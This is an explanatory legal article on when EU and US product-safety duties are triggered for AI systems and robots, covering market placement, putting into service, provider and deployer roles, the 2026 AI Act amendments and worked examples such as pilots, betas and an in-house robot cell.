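# Testing, Service and Market Placement: When EU and US Product Law Begins to Apply to AI Systems and Robots

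## How product law decides when its duties begin

Product safety law governs how companies design, test, document and sell things that can injure people. In the European Union and the United States, it covers cars, toys, pacemakers, factory presses and, in the EU since 2024, artificial intelligence. Most of these rules begin to bind a company at a particular event, called the trigger, rather than when it builds a prototype. The trigger can be an event such as a product's first sale, its first use, or its entry into trade between US states.

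A toaster maker's duties have clearly begun once the factory finishes the toaster and a retailer buys it. For AI systems and robots, it is harder to tell when duties begin. A robot maker may test ten machines in a customer's warehouse for three months, charge for them by the hour without selling any, and change their software every week. An AI developer may use a model inside its own company long before any customer sees it. Whether product law applies to these activities depends on whether they count as the event that triggers duties under the relevant statute.

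### Why the law needs an event

Before a product is placed on the market, the duties fall on its maker. EU law requires a conformity assessment, the procedure by which the maker shows that the product meets the legal requirements. For some riskier products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body must take part. After the product is placed on the market, public authorities can inspect it, demand its documentation and order a recall. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) separate the two stages by quoting the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which describes market surveillance as the controls that national authorities carry out once a product is on the market.

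Product law separates development from market placement or entry into service for practical reasons. A maker cannot certify a design that does not yet exist, and it usually has to build several versions that would fail the assessment before one passes. If duties began with the first prototype, authorities would have to supervise laboratories. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, likewise excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, although this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Harm caused by a product before it reaches the market or enters service, or by one that never does, can therefore fall entirely outside product law.

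EU product laws use three terms for the event that starts their duties, and the definitions vary slightly from one law to the next. The AI Act's definitions are typical, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them with the latest changes. *Making available on the market* means supplying a system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. *Placing on the market* is the first making available, so a maker places a product on the market once, and retailers who resell it only make it available. *Putting into service* means supplying a system for first use in the EU for its intended purpose, either directly to the organisation that will use it or for the supplier's own use. Of the three terms, this is the one that can apply to a company that builds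 a system, never sells it, and switches it on in its own plant.

US federal law has no shared vocabulary of this kind. Congress wrote each product statute separately and relied on its constitutional power over commerce among the states, which is why the terms that trigger their duties mention commerce so often. The widest is *introduction into interstate commerce*. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act forbids introducing a vehicle that fails a federal safety standard into interstate commerce, which can happen on a public road without any sale. For medical devices, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act ties premarket notification to introduction into interstate commerce *for commercial distribution*. Food and Drug Administration regulations define commercial distribution as distributing a device held or offered for sale, and exclude transfers within a corporate group. The Consumer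 Product Safety Act uses *distribution in commerce*, which covers selling a product in commerce, introducing it into commerce, and holding it for sale afterwards.

The United States has no general pre-market rules for AI software, and no federal statute requires developers to assess a system before release merely because it is an AI system. The EU question of whether a system has been placed on the market therefore often has no American counterpart. Federal pre-market rules apply to an AI program only when it also belongs to a category they cover, such as software that diagnoses disease and so counts as a medical device.

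### Provider and deployer

The AI Act divides most of its duties between two roles. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems), or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In an example from the European Commission's question-and-answer page, the developer of a CV-screening tool is a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer.

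Under the EU AI Act, providers have heavier duties than deployers. The provider of a high-risk system must complete the conformity assessment, run a quality management system, register the system in a public EU database and report serious incidents. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor its performance and tell affected employees before using it at a workplace. The Act also covers a provider in California that places a system on the EU market, as well as providers and deployers in any non-EU country if people use the system's output in the EU.

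One company can be both provider and deployer. A logistics firm that writes its own shift-allocation system and runs it in its own depots is the provider because it has put the system into service under its own name, and the deployer because it uses the system.

Someone else can also become the provider. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25, a distributor, deployer or other third party takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general office assistant to rank job applicants could become a provider in this way. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider documentation, information about known failures and technical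 access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

### Finding the law that governs the product

Whether a pilot, a lease or an in-house tool has triggered legal duties depends first on which laws cover the product, because different laws have different triggers. The same pilot can trigger duties under one law but not another. Several laws often apply together. For example, a hospital delivery robot with a wireless connection is a machine and a piece of radio equipment, and it probably contains several AI systems.

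The AI Act's threshold is its definition of an AI system, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A conveyor belt that stops whenever a light beam breaks makes no such inference, and ordinary machinery law covers it. The Act imposes few or no duties for most AI systems. Its heavier obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, which it defines through two annexes, and to general-purpose AI models.

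Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Whether a system falls under one of these uses depends on the purpose the provider intends, as it appears in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Some systems within these areas are not classed as high-risk under Article 6(3) because they pose no significant risk, but the provider has to document that judgement before placing the system on the market or putting it into service.

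In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats an AI system, such as a general-purpose assistant, as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples and advertising suggest them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but a provider would be unwise to plan on a more lenient reading.

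Annex I covers products that already have their own EU safety laws. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product's own law requires a third-party conformity assessment.

The first condition depends on the meaning of "safety component", which the EU legislature tightened in 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation do not qualify unless a fault in them would endanger health and safety. The European Commission gives two examples from household heating. Software that tunes combustion in a gas appliance to improve efficiency is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Software that learns when a household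 wants heating is not, because a fault would at worst cause discomfort and a larger bill.

On the second condition, many makers can avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards, which are technical standards that create a legal presumption of compliance. Under the draft guidelines, the AI system is still high-risk if the product's own law allows internal checks only when the maker applies such standards. However, under amended Article 43(3), high-risk status does not by itself oblige the maker to bring in a notified body.

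How much of the AI Act applies to a product depends on which of Annex I's two sections covers it. Section A includes toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. The Act applies directly to these products, alongside their own product law, and manufacturers include the AI requirements in the conformity assessment they already have to do. The Commission must also adopt measures by 2 August 2027 specifying where product law may displace the Act's requirements because it already gives equivalent protection. Section B includes motor vehicles, aircraft and drones, railways and marine equipment. The Act's requirements apply to manufacturers of these products only when the EU writes them into the sector's own rules.

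General-purpose AI models fall outside both annexes. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating point operations. The Act's definition of putting into service covers only AI systems, so the duties for models begin only when a model is placed on the market.

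### Robots after the 2026 amendment

Until July 2026, machinery was the first entry in Section A, and a robot maker could expect to comply with the AI Act's whole high-risk chapter as well as machinery law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted that entry and added the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, to Section B. The stated reason was overlap between the AI Act and machinery law. Most robots are machinery in EU law, so the change moved them to Section B too. Surgical robots remain in Section A as medical devices, and robotic toys remain there as toys. Self-driving cars and drones were already in Section B.

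Amended Article 2(2) sets out what is left of the Act for a high-risk AI system in a Section B product:

- Article 6(1), which supplies the classification itself;
- Article 60a, a new provision under which member states may allow testing in real-world conditions;
- Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other EU laws and contain the transitional and review clauses;
- Articles 57 to 59, on regulatory sandboxes (supervised schemes for developing and testing new systems), but only in so far as the sector's own law has taken over the Act's high-risk requirements.

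The provider and deployer duties of the high-risk chapter are not on the list, but they are meant to apply in part through machinery law. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (unrelated to Annex III of the AI Act), and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and its articles on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

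The legislature aimed for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and robot makers may end up with duties close to those they would have faced anyway. Users of robots probably will not, because Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties, is absent both from Article 2(2) and from the list of provisions that the Commission has to carry over. On the present text, a warehouse operator using a robot with a high-risk safety system will have to follow workplace safety law, but the AI Act will not require it to assign trained people to oversee the robot or to tell staff before using it.

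Some summaries still place robots in Section A. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, before the amendment, so their account of what applies to Section B products is out of date. Their examples remain useful for classification. In one, a computer vision system that detects a person inside a robot cell and slows or stops the machine is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury.

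Article 2(2) limits the Act only for AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), so the parts of a single robot can fall under different rules. For example, a warehouse robot might have four AI functions. The first detects people and triggers a safe stop. It is a safety component, and if the robot needs third-party assessment under machinery law, the function falls under Section B and will be subject to the new machinery requirements once they apply. The second plans routes for efficiency, but if a planning error could drive a heavy machine into a worker, it is also a safety component and the same rules apply. The third is a voice interface whose failure would only annoy people. It is outside Article 2(2), and the Act's ordinary transparency rules apply to it. The fourth scores warehouse staff on their speed, which is an Annex III employment use. The machinery change does not remove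 this function from the high-risk chapter, and its provider owes the full set of duties.

A wireless connection does not bring the robot back into Section A. That section still lists radio equipment, and a connected robot is normally radio equipment as well as a machine. But under new Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the second condition if it needs third-party assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as interference with the radio spectrum. The European Commission notes that makers can assess the safety aspects of radio equipment by internal control, without a notified body, even if they do not apply harmonised standards.

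### When the AI Act's rules apply

A trigger has legal effect only if the rule behind it is already in application, and the AI Act is coming into application in stages. Most of its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the bulk of the remaining provisions since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems were originally to follow on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The amendment postponed both dates:

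- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of an Annex III use;
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk because of an Annex I product.

*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, notes that the delay covers the high-risk chapter but not the other obligations such systems may have, notably transparency. For robots in Section B, the 2028 date is instead the deadline for the new requirements in machinery law to apply.

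The delay came largely from missing technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Because of the postponement, the date a system is placed on the market or put into service can decide whether the high-risk rules apply to it at all. Under amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a provider that lawfully places a single unit of a given type and model on the market in time can keep supplying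 units of the same type without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Suppose a company pilots a recruitment tool with one customer in autumn 2027. If the pilot counts as placing on the market, the company can keep selling the unchanged tool after 2 December 2027 without the high-risk duties. If the pilot was only a test, all of those duties apply from the first real sale in January 2028. Companies normally prefer to argue that a pilot comes before placing on the market, but this company would benefit from arguing the opposite, at least if the tool's design stays stable. That is a strong assumption for software that its maker retrains every few months.

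### The triggers compared

The table compares the AI Act with the other regimes that most often govern AI products and robots. "Own use" means use of a product by the organisation that made it or had it made. The EU machinery row applies to both the Machinery Directive and the regulation that replaces it on 20 January 2027.

The entry for general-purpose models is "sometimes" because a recital of the AI Act treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and supplies that system or puts it into service, with an exception for some purely internal processes. EU medical device law treats a device that a hospital makes and uses itself as put into service, though under lighter rules. US radio rules restrict the operation of unauthorised equipment as well as its marketing. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act places its duties on the employer, not the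 machine's maker, so a robot company that puts prototypes to work among its own staff is covered from the first day, regardless of its sales plans.

| Regime | Trigger | Can the maker's own use set it off? |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | |
| AI Act: AI systems | Placing on the market or putting into service | Yes |
| AI Act: general-purpose AI models | Placing on the market | Sometimes |
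| Machinery | Placing on the market or putting into service | Yes |
| Medical devices | Placing on the market or putting into service | Yes (hospitals) |
| General product safety (consumer products) | Placing or making available on the market | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act (connected hardware and software) | Placing or making available on the market | No |
| **United States** | | |
| Motor vehicles | Manufacture for sale, sale, import, or introduction into interstate commerce | Yes |
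| Medical devices (premarket notification) | Introduction into interstate commerce for commercial distribution | Rarely |
| Consumer products | Manufacture for sale, sale, import, or distribution in commerce | No |
| Radio equipment | Marketing (including sale, lease and import) or operation | Yes |
| Workplace machines | Exposure of employees to a hazard at work | Yes |

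## Deciding whether an AI system has been placed on the EU market

For most AI providers in the EU, the first legal trigger will be placing a system on the market. Articles 3(9) and 3(10) of the AI Act set four conditions, which a provider can check in order: there is a supply, it is for distribution or use in the EU, it is part of a commercial activity, and it is the first such supply. If any condition is not met, the provider has not placed the system on the market, although it may still have put it into service. The 2026 amendment did not change either definition.

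The AI Act does not define "supply" or "commercial activity". The European Commission's Blue Guide (2022) explains these terms most fully. It is relevant to the AI Act because the Act uses the same definitions as the product laws the guide explains, and because the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) refer to it on this point. However, the guide is two years older than the Act, and its sections on placing on the market contain no software examples.

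Neither the 2025 guidelines nor the Blue Guide binds a court. The Commission will base its enforcement on the 2025 guidelines, which gives providers a practical reason to follow them. The law firm Noerr, in *EU's new Blue Guide* (2022), objected that the Commission sometimes uses the Blue Guide to widen legal definitions beyond the wording of the legislation and calls this interpretation.

### Supply

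The Commission's Blue Guide describes a supply as a written or verbal offer or agreement between at least two people or organisations to transfer ownership, possession or another right in a product. Sales, loans, hire, leases and gifts all qualify, and physical handover is not required.

A supply needs two parties, so a company that builds a system and uses it itself has not supplied it, and only the rules on putting into service can apply. A subsidiary is a separate legal person, however, so a parent company that passes a finished system to its subsidiary may already have made a supply.

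The Commission's guidance counts an offer, including an invitation to purchase or an advertising campaign, as supply if the product already exists. The guidance may go further than the statute here, since in ordinary English a company that advertises a product has not yet supplied it. An agreement to build a product later does not count. If a developer signs a contract in March to build a claims-handling system for an insurer and finishes it in September, signing the contract does not place the system on the market, because the system does not exist yet.

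### Distribution or use on the EU market

An AI system is placed on the EU market only if it is supplied for end use in the EU. A developer in Munich that builds a system solely for a client in Brazil does not place it on the EU market.

For online offers, the Commission asks whether the seller directs its activities at an EU country. It looks at where the seller will deliver, which languages the site uses and which means of payment it accepts. A website does not meet the test just because people in the EU can open it. An American developer whose service merely loads in Paris is therefore in a different position from one that bills in euros and offers a French interface, as most large AI services do.

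According to the Commission, authorities may check a product once a seller aims an online offer at EU users, even if nobody has bought it. Where an EU customer buys directly from a seller abroad, the Commission treats the product as placed on the market later, when the customer has ordered a specific finished product and the seller has confirmed the order. For a hosted AI service, the closest equivalent is probably the confirmation of the first EU customer's account. A cautious provider would have its documents ready when it opens the offer to EU users.

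Models can also reach the EU market through someone else's product. Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model to a software company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a system that it sells in the EU. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats the model as placed on the EU market at that point and the developer as its provider. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including inside other companies' systems, the software company becomes the provider of the model as well as of the system.

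### Commercial activity

Payment is irrelevant, so a free chatbot or a free trial can meet the definition. The supply must take place in a business-related context, which the Commission judges case by case from the regularity of the supplies, the nature of the product and the supplier's intentions. It would normally exclude occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities, but a non-profit organisation can carry on a commercial activity if it operates in a business-like context.

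The test is hardest to apply to universities and research institutes. A laboratory that posts one model alongside a paper can fairly argue that it is not engaged in commercial activity. That argument is weaker if the laboratory releases new versions on a schedule and supports companies that build on them.

Charging does affect other duties under the Act. Developers of open-source models can be exempt from some documentation duties if they do not monetise the model, and the Commission counts paid hosting and advertising as monetisation. But an exempt developer has usually still placed its model on the market, and it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

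### First supply, unit by unit

A product is placed on the EU market only once, when it is first supplied in any EU country. The Commission applies this rule to each individual product, not to the product type. A factory that makes 1,000 identical robots and sells them one by one therefore places robots on the market 1,000 times. If a new safety law takes effect after the 600th sale, the remaining 400 robots must comply with it. A supplier that rents out the same machine repeatedly places it on the market only once, at the first rental.

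Software fits this scheme badly, because a provider can copy it without limit or run a single copy for every customer. The Commission has not said what a unit of hosted software is, but its 2025 guidelines do cover new versions of general-purpose models. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run (the main training run that builds its general abilities), and whatever its own provider does to it afterwards belongs to the same model. A developer that fine-tunes its model every week does not place a new model on the market each time.

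As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a company that modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10^24 floating point operations, the threshold is 10^24. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would meet it.

For products in general, the Blue Guide treats a software update as creating a new product if the update changes the original functions, type or performance in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, it also changes the hazard or raises the risk, and the maker then makes the product available again or, where the law covers this, puts it into service. A patch that fixes a security hole would not normally create a new product, but an update that lets a warehouse robot carry people probably would.

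### What does not count as placing

In the Blue Guide, the Commission lists eight situations in which it considers that no placing takes place:

- a company makes a product for its own use, unless the relevant law covers own use;
- a consumer buys a product while visiting a non-EU country and brings it home for personal use;
- a manufacturer outside the EU passes a product to the representative it has engaged in the EU to ensure compliance;
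- a product is in transit, in a free zone or under another special customs procedure;
- a company in the EU makes a product for export;
- a maker transfers pre-production units for testing or validation while they are still in the manufacturing stage;
- an exhibitor displays or operates a product under controlled conditions at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration;
- a manufacturer or importer holds a product in stock and has not yet supplied it.

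The entry on pre-production units matters most to AI developers. It applies only if the transfer is for testing or validation and the unit is still in the manufacturing stage. A robot maker that sends an unfinished arm to a laboratory for load tests meets both conditions. Lending a finished arm to a factory that is deciding whether to buy it does not qualify, because a loan is a supply.

At trade fairs, controlled conditions mean that the prototype is safe and completely supervised, with expert operators and restricted public contact. A visible sign must also state that the company may not place the product on the market or put it into service until it complies. A humanoid robot walking freely among visitors at a technology show would be hard to fit within this exception.

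A finished model on its developer's servers that no outsider can use is the software equivalent of unsold stock. However, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat some internal uses of a general-purpose model as placing it on the market, including use in processes essential to providing a service to third parties.

### Downloads, hosted access and betas

Downloads are the easiest case. A developer that uploads a general-purpose model to a public repository for EU users places the model on the market with the first upload and remains its provider even if another company runs the repository. Copying the model onto a customer's own computers also counts as placing it on the market.

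Hosted access is harder to classify in principle, because the customer never receives a copy. The Blue Guide defines placing on the market in terms of a transfer of ownership, possession or another property right, and a person who uses an AI system through a website acquires none of these. The guide also excludes transfers of intellectual property rights, although software normally reaches customers under a copyright licence. Read literally, this definition would exclude much of the AI industry.

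The Commission has rejected that reading for models. In its 2025 guidelines, the examples of placing a model on the market include offering access through an application programming interface (API, a connection through which other programs call the model), a cloud service or a website chatbot. The guidelines do not cover AI systems as such, but Article 3(10) uses the word "supply" for both systems and models, so it would be odd if hosting counted for one and not the other. The European Union's 2026 amending regulation supports the same conclusion. In explaining a new ban on placing certain image generators on the market or putting them into service, the legislature discusses providers that keep control of their systems through a platform or web interface. That discussion would make little sense if offering a hosted system counted as neither. Providers should assume that hosted access is a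 supply.

A company that offers an API may be supplying a general-purpose model, an AI system or both. If customers can call a general-purpose model and build what they like with it, the company has placed a model on the market, and a customer that turns the model into a product may become the provider of a system. If the API instead takes in job applications and returns a ranked shortlist, the company is supplying an AI system for hiring. If that system runs on the company's own general-purpose model, the company has placed the model on the market too.

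Neither the Blue Guide's sections on placing nor the Commission's 2025 examples mention a beta, the trial release of software before its official launch, so the general conditions in the definition apply. These do not require the product to be mature. A free public beta that people in the EU can join meets all of them, since the developer supplies the system for use, does so as part of its business, and has not supplied it there before.

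A label such as "preview" or "experimental" is weak protection against a finding that an AI system has been placed on the market. The developer's best argument is that a beta resembles a pre-production unit because work on it continues. But work on almost all AI software continues after launch, and the Commission describes a model's life as including development after it is placed on the market. Members of the public who use a beta for their own purposes are also hard to describe as testers of an unfinished unit.

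An invited beta may or may not count as placing an AI system on the market. Supply to one customer is enough, so a small number of users does not rule it out. How the customers use the system probably matters more. If ten companies run an unfinished version on dummy data and report faults under a written test agreement, this looks much like a transfer of pre-production units. If the same companies use it to answer their own customers, they have received a product for use, and the provider should treat the beta as a placing on the market. For sensitive uses such as hiring, the AI Act's own testing rules also apply to tests on real people, and the question has to be answered separately under those rules.

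### The exception for existing types

Under amended Article 111(2) of the AI Act, read with recital 39 of the amending regulation, one unit lawfully on the market or in service before the high-risk rules apply protects later units of the same type from those rules. Without this provision, the unit rule would require a company that had sold a hiring system for years to bring every copy sold from 2 December 2027 into line with the high-risk rules, even if the product had not changed.

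The rule about types appears in the recital, while the article refers only to systems that have been placed on the market. Recitals guide courts in reading EU legislation but are not binding by themselves. The recital also protects further units only as long as the design "remains unchanged", whereas the article withdraws protection only after significant changes. A small bug fix could therefore end protection under the recital but not under the article. The same recital later refers to significant changes too, so the more lenient reading seems better. The Blue Guide's test for software updates is a reasonable working guide until the Commission or a court offers something more specific.

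Suppose that a firm has finished a system that ranks job applicants, an Annex III employment use. It sells the system to a private employer on 15 November 2027, and the employer starts using it that week. The sale meets all four conditions for placing a system on the market. The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so the sale is lawful as long as the system breaks no other rule, such as the Act's prohibitions. During 2028 the firm can sell the same system to 200 more employers without a conformity assessment. If it adds a feature in June 2028 that scores applicants' video interviews, it has very likely changed the design significantly, and the full set of high-risk duties will apply.

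In autumn 2027, firm B tests its system with three employers under the AI Act's rules for testing in real-world conditions. The employers use the system on real applicants. Although this resembles firm A's sale, Article 3(57) provides that such testing does not count as placing on the market or putting into service if the provider meets all the conditions for the test. On 2 December 2027 firm B therefore has no unit on the market or in service, so Article 111(2) does not cover its system. When it makes its first sale in January 2028, the high-risk duties apply in full.

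The firm that went through the supervised procedure has more duties than the one that simply sold its product. A third firm that gave its finished system to an employer for free in November 2027 would also have fewer duties than firm B, because payment is irrelevant.

Firm B can still protect itself by making one genuine supply of the finished system outside the test before the cut-off. It should keep the contract and a record of the exact version it delivered, because the protection depends on the date of the first unit and on whether later units match it. Breaking the test conditions would be a poor way to gain the same protection. The exclusion in Article 3(57) would no longer apply, but firm B would then have to show that it had *lawfully* placed the system on the market.

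The exception covers only the high-risk rules. The Act's prohibitions apply to old and new systems alike, and the European Union gave generative AI a much shorter transition. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text.

### The planned European Product Act

The Commission is preparing a European Product Act to revise the common framework behind these definitions. According to the law firm CMS's *EU product rules overhaul*, the Commission opened two consultations on 12 November 2025, one on the shared rules for CE marking and conformity assessment and the other on the regulation under which national authorities police products already on the market. At the time, the Commission planned to adopt the Act in the third quarter of 2026.

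It appears to have missed that date and not to have published a proposal for the Act by early December 2026. The law firm MAAK reports that a proposal on standardisation, one part of the planned reform, has followed. According to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, a group of member states had asked in May for standardisation to be handled separately and for a single proposal to cover the common framework and market surveillance. On 10 September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft law on non-compliant imports that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. That draft may be all or part of the Product Act.

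In *Towards the EU Product Act*, the European consumer organisation BEUC asks the Commission for stronger rules on placing consumer products on the market, mainly because of unsafe goods from online sellers outside the EU.

Even a published proposal would not change the law until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. The AI Act also has its own definitions in Articles 3(9) and 3(10), and a new general framework would not change them unless it expressly amended them. The framework could still affect AI providers indirectly if the Commission revised the Blue Guide to match, because the Guide provides most of the detail on what counts as a supply.

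## Deciding whether a system built for the maker's own use has been put into service

A company that builds an AI system only for its own use may put it into service even though it does not place it on the market. If the system is high-risk, putting it into service gives the company the same provider duties as selling it would.

### The elements of Article 3(11)

Article 3(11) of the AI Act covers supply to a deployer and supply "for own use". Its four elements are supply, first use, use in the Union, and intended purpose.

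The word *supply* is hard to apply to a system built for the maker's own use, because the European Commission's Blue Guide describes a supply as a dealing between at least two parties. If that applied here, the words "for own use" would cover nothing, since no company makes an agreement with itself. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Matteo Pistillo (2025) of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research infers that the word means making the system available. On this reading, a developer that opens a system to its own staff supplies it for its own use. Pistillo writes mainly about advanced AI developers and regards their position as an open question. There is less doubt about ordinary systems. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, putting into service covers in-house development and deployment under the Commission's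 guidelines on the Act's prohibitions.

The Blue Guide defines *first use* as the moment when the end user first uses the product in the EU for its intended purpose. If an employer provides a product for its employees, their first use counts. The AI Act refers instead to supply *for* first use, which could mean the day staff receive access, even if nobody logs in for a week. For lifts, the Commission already uses the earlier moment, when first use becomes possible. A firm that completes its documents before it grants access will have them ready in time on either reading.

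The phrase *in the Union* is easy to apply when the users work in the EU. A bank with loan officers in Frankfurt uses its system in the EU even if the servers are in Virginia. The phrase is harder to apply to a New York bank that scores German applicants from its New York office. Article 2(1)(c) covers that bank as a deployer if people use the system's output in the EU. The bank is less clearly a provider, because own use counts as putting into service only if it takes place in the EU.

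*Intended purpose* is harder to establish when a company sells nothing and has no brochures. Internal papers such as the technical file, the staff guide and perhaps the memo on which managers approved the project then matter more. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems leave this assessment to the provider, supervised by national authorities, and suggest asking those authorities or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk when in doubt. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the provider must make the assessment before putting the system into service, and that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

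### When development ends

Article 2(8), the AI Act's exclusion for development work, sets no time limit or maximum number of testers, and does not specify what evidence marks the end of development. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reports that stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on how the research exemptions work in practice. For now, a company has to judge whether development has ended from how its staff use the system.

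| Evidence | Suggests development | Suggests service |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A test plan tells staff what to check | A procedure tells staff how to do their work with the system |
| Access | Developers and named testers | Ordinary staff, as part of their jobs |
| Outputs | Nobody acts on them | Staff base real decisions or products on them |
| Supervision | Engineers watch every run and can discard the result | Engineers step in when staff report a fault |
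| Previous method | It still does the work | The company has stopped using it or keeps it as a backup |

The maker's reliance on a system's outputs should usually weigh most, because it is closest to the system's purpose. A credit score exists to inform lending decisions, so the first real decision that uses it is strong evidence that the scoring system is in service, even if only five people have access. Supervision is weaker evidence that a system is still being tested, because engineers often stay beside a new machine for weeks after it has started making goods for customers.

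The easiest precaution is a dated release decision that names the version, which staff may use it and for which tasks. Without one, an authority would probably have to work out from access logs and emails when the system was put into service, and it might choose an earlier date than the company intended.

### Own use in other product laws

EU product laws treat own use in three ways. Machinery law covers it fully. Article 3(18) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a manufacturer as someone who markets machinery under their own name, having made it or had it made, or someone who makes machinery and puts it into service for their own use. Both have the same duties. The Blue Guide also lists measuring instruments, equipment for explosive atmospheres and civil explosives as areas where the law covers own use. It does not count products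 that private individuals occasionally make for themselves outside any business.

Medical device law includes a hospital's own devices, under Article 5(4) of the Medical Device Regulation, but lightens the duties. Article 5(5) removes most of the regulation's requirements, including CE marking and assessment by a notified body, but keeps the basic safety and performance requirements. To benefit, a hospital must:

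- keep the device within its own legal entity;
- make and use it under an appropriate quality management system;
- justify why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance;
- publish a declaration about the device;
- review experience from clinical use and correct faults.

The exemption does not extend to devices made on an industrial scale.

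This exemption may also take a hospital's own software out of the AI Act's high-risk category. If a company sold software that finds tumours on scans, a notified body would normally have to assess it, and it would then be high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act. A hospital that writes such software for its own scans and meets the conditions of Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation needs no third-party assessment, so the software seems to fall outside Article 6(1). An authority could argue that the test depends on the kind of product and not on who made it, but the Act's text gives this argument little support. Emergency triage software would be high-risk anyway, because Annex III lists it separately.

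The third group of laws applies only to products supplied to others, so it does not cover systems that a company builds for its own use. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, covers connected products that a company makes available on the market, which excludes software that a bank builds and keeps for itself. Some US law is similar. In *CPG Sec. 390.100 Definition of "Commerce"*, the FDA accepts that a company making an electronic product solely for its own business has not introduced it "into commerce" under the rules on radiation-emitting products, although another prohibition in the same statute still applies.

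### Case one: a factory builds its own robot cell

A car-parts factory in Spain buys a robot arm, a gripper and several cameras to build a robot cell that it will never sell. Its engineers connect the parts to a conveyor and train a vision model that stops the arm when a person comes too close.

A factory that combines a robot arm with other machines into a cell for its own use is the cell's manufacturer, because machinery law treats several machines that work as a controlled whole as one machine. The arm's paperwork does not cover the cell. A bare arm that cannot perform a specific task by itself is *partly completed machinery*, so its maker supplies only assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which lists the safety requirements the arm meets so far. If an integrator hired by the factory delivers the finished cell under its own name, the integrator is the manufacturer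 instead. If both companies contribute engineers, their contract should settle who signs the declaration of conformity.

Suppose the engineers run the cell with scrap parts in March 2027 and operators start the first production shift on 10 May. The factory puts the cell into service on 10 May, because the cell's purpose is to make parts and the March runs only tested it. National workplace safety law protects the engineers in March all the same. By 10 May the factory must have:

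- technical documentation showing that the cell meets the health and safety requirements;
- a completed conformity assessment;
- a signed EU declaration of conformity and a CE marking on the cell;
- identifying details on the cell, including the year of construction;
- instructions in a language its operators easily understand.

The maker must keep the documentation and the declaration for at least ten years. An authority with good reason can also ask for the source code of the safety software.

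The conformity assessment could delay the project because the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Whether this includes a model that stops learning after training is debatable. The factory should ask a notified body well before the first shift, since retrofitting a different safety system in April would cost far more.

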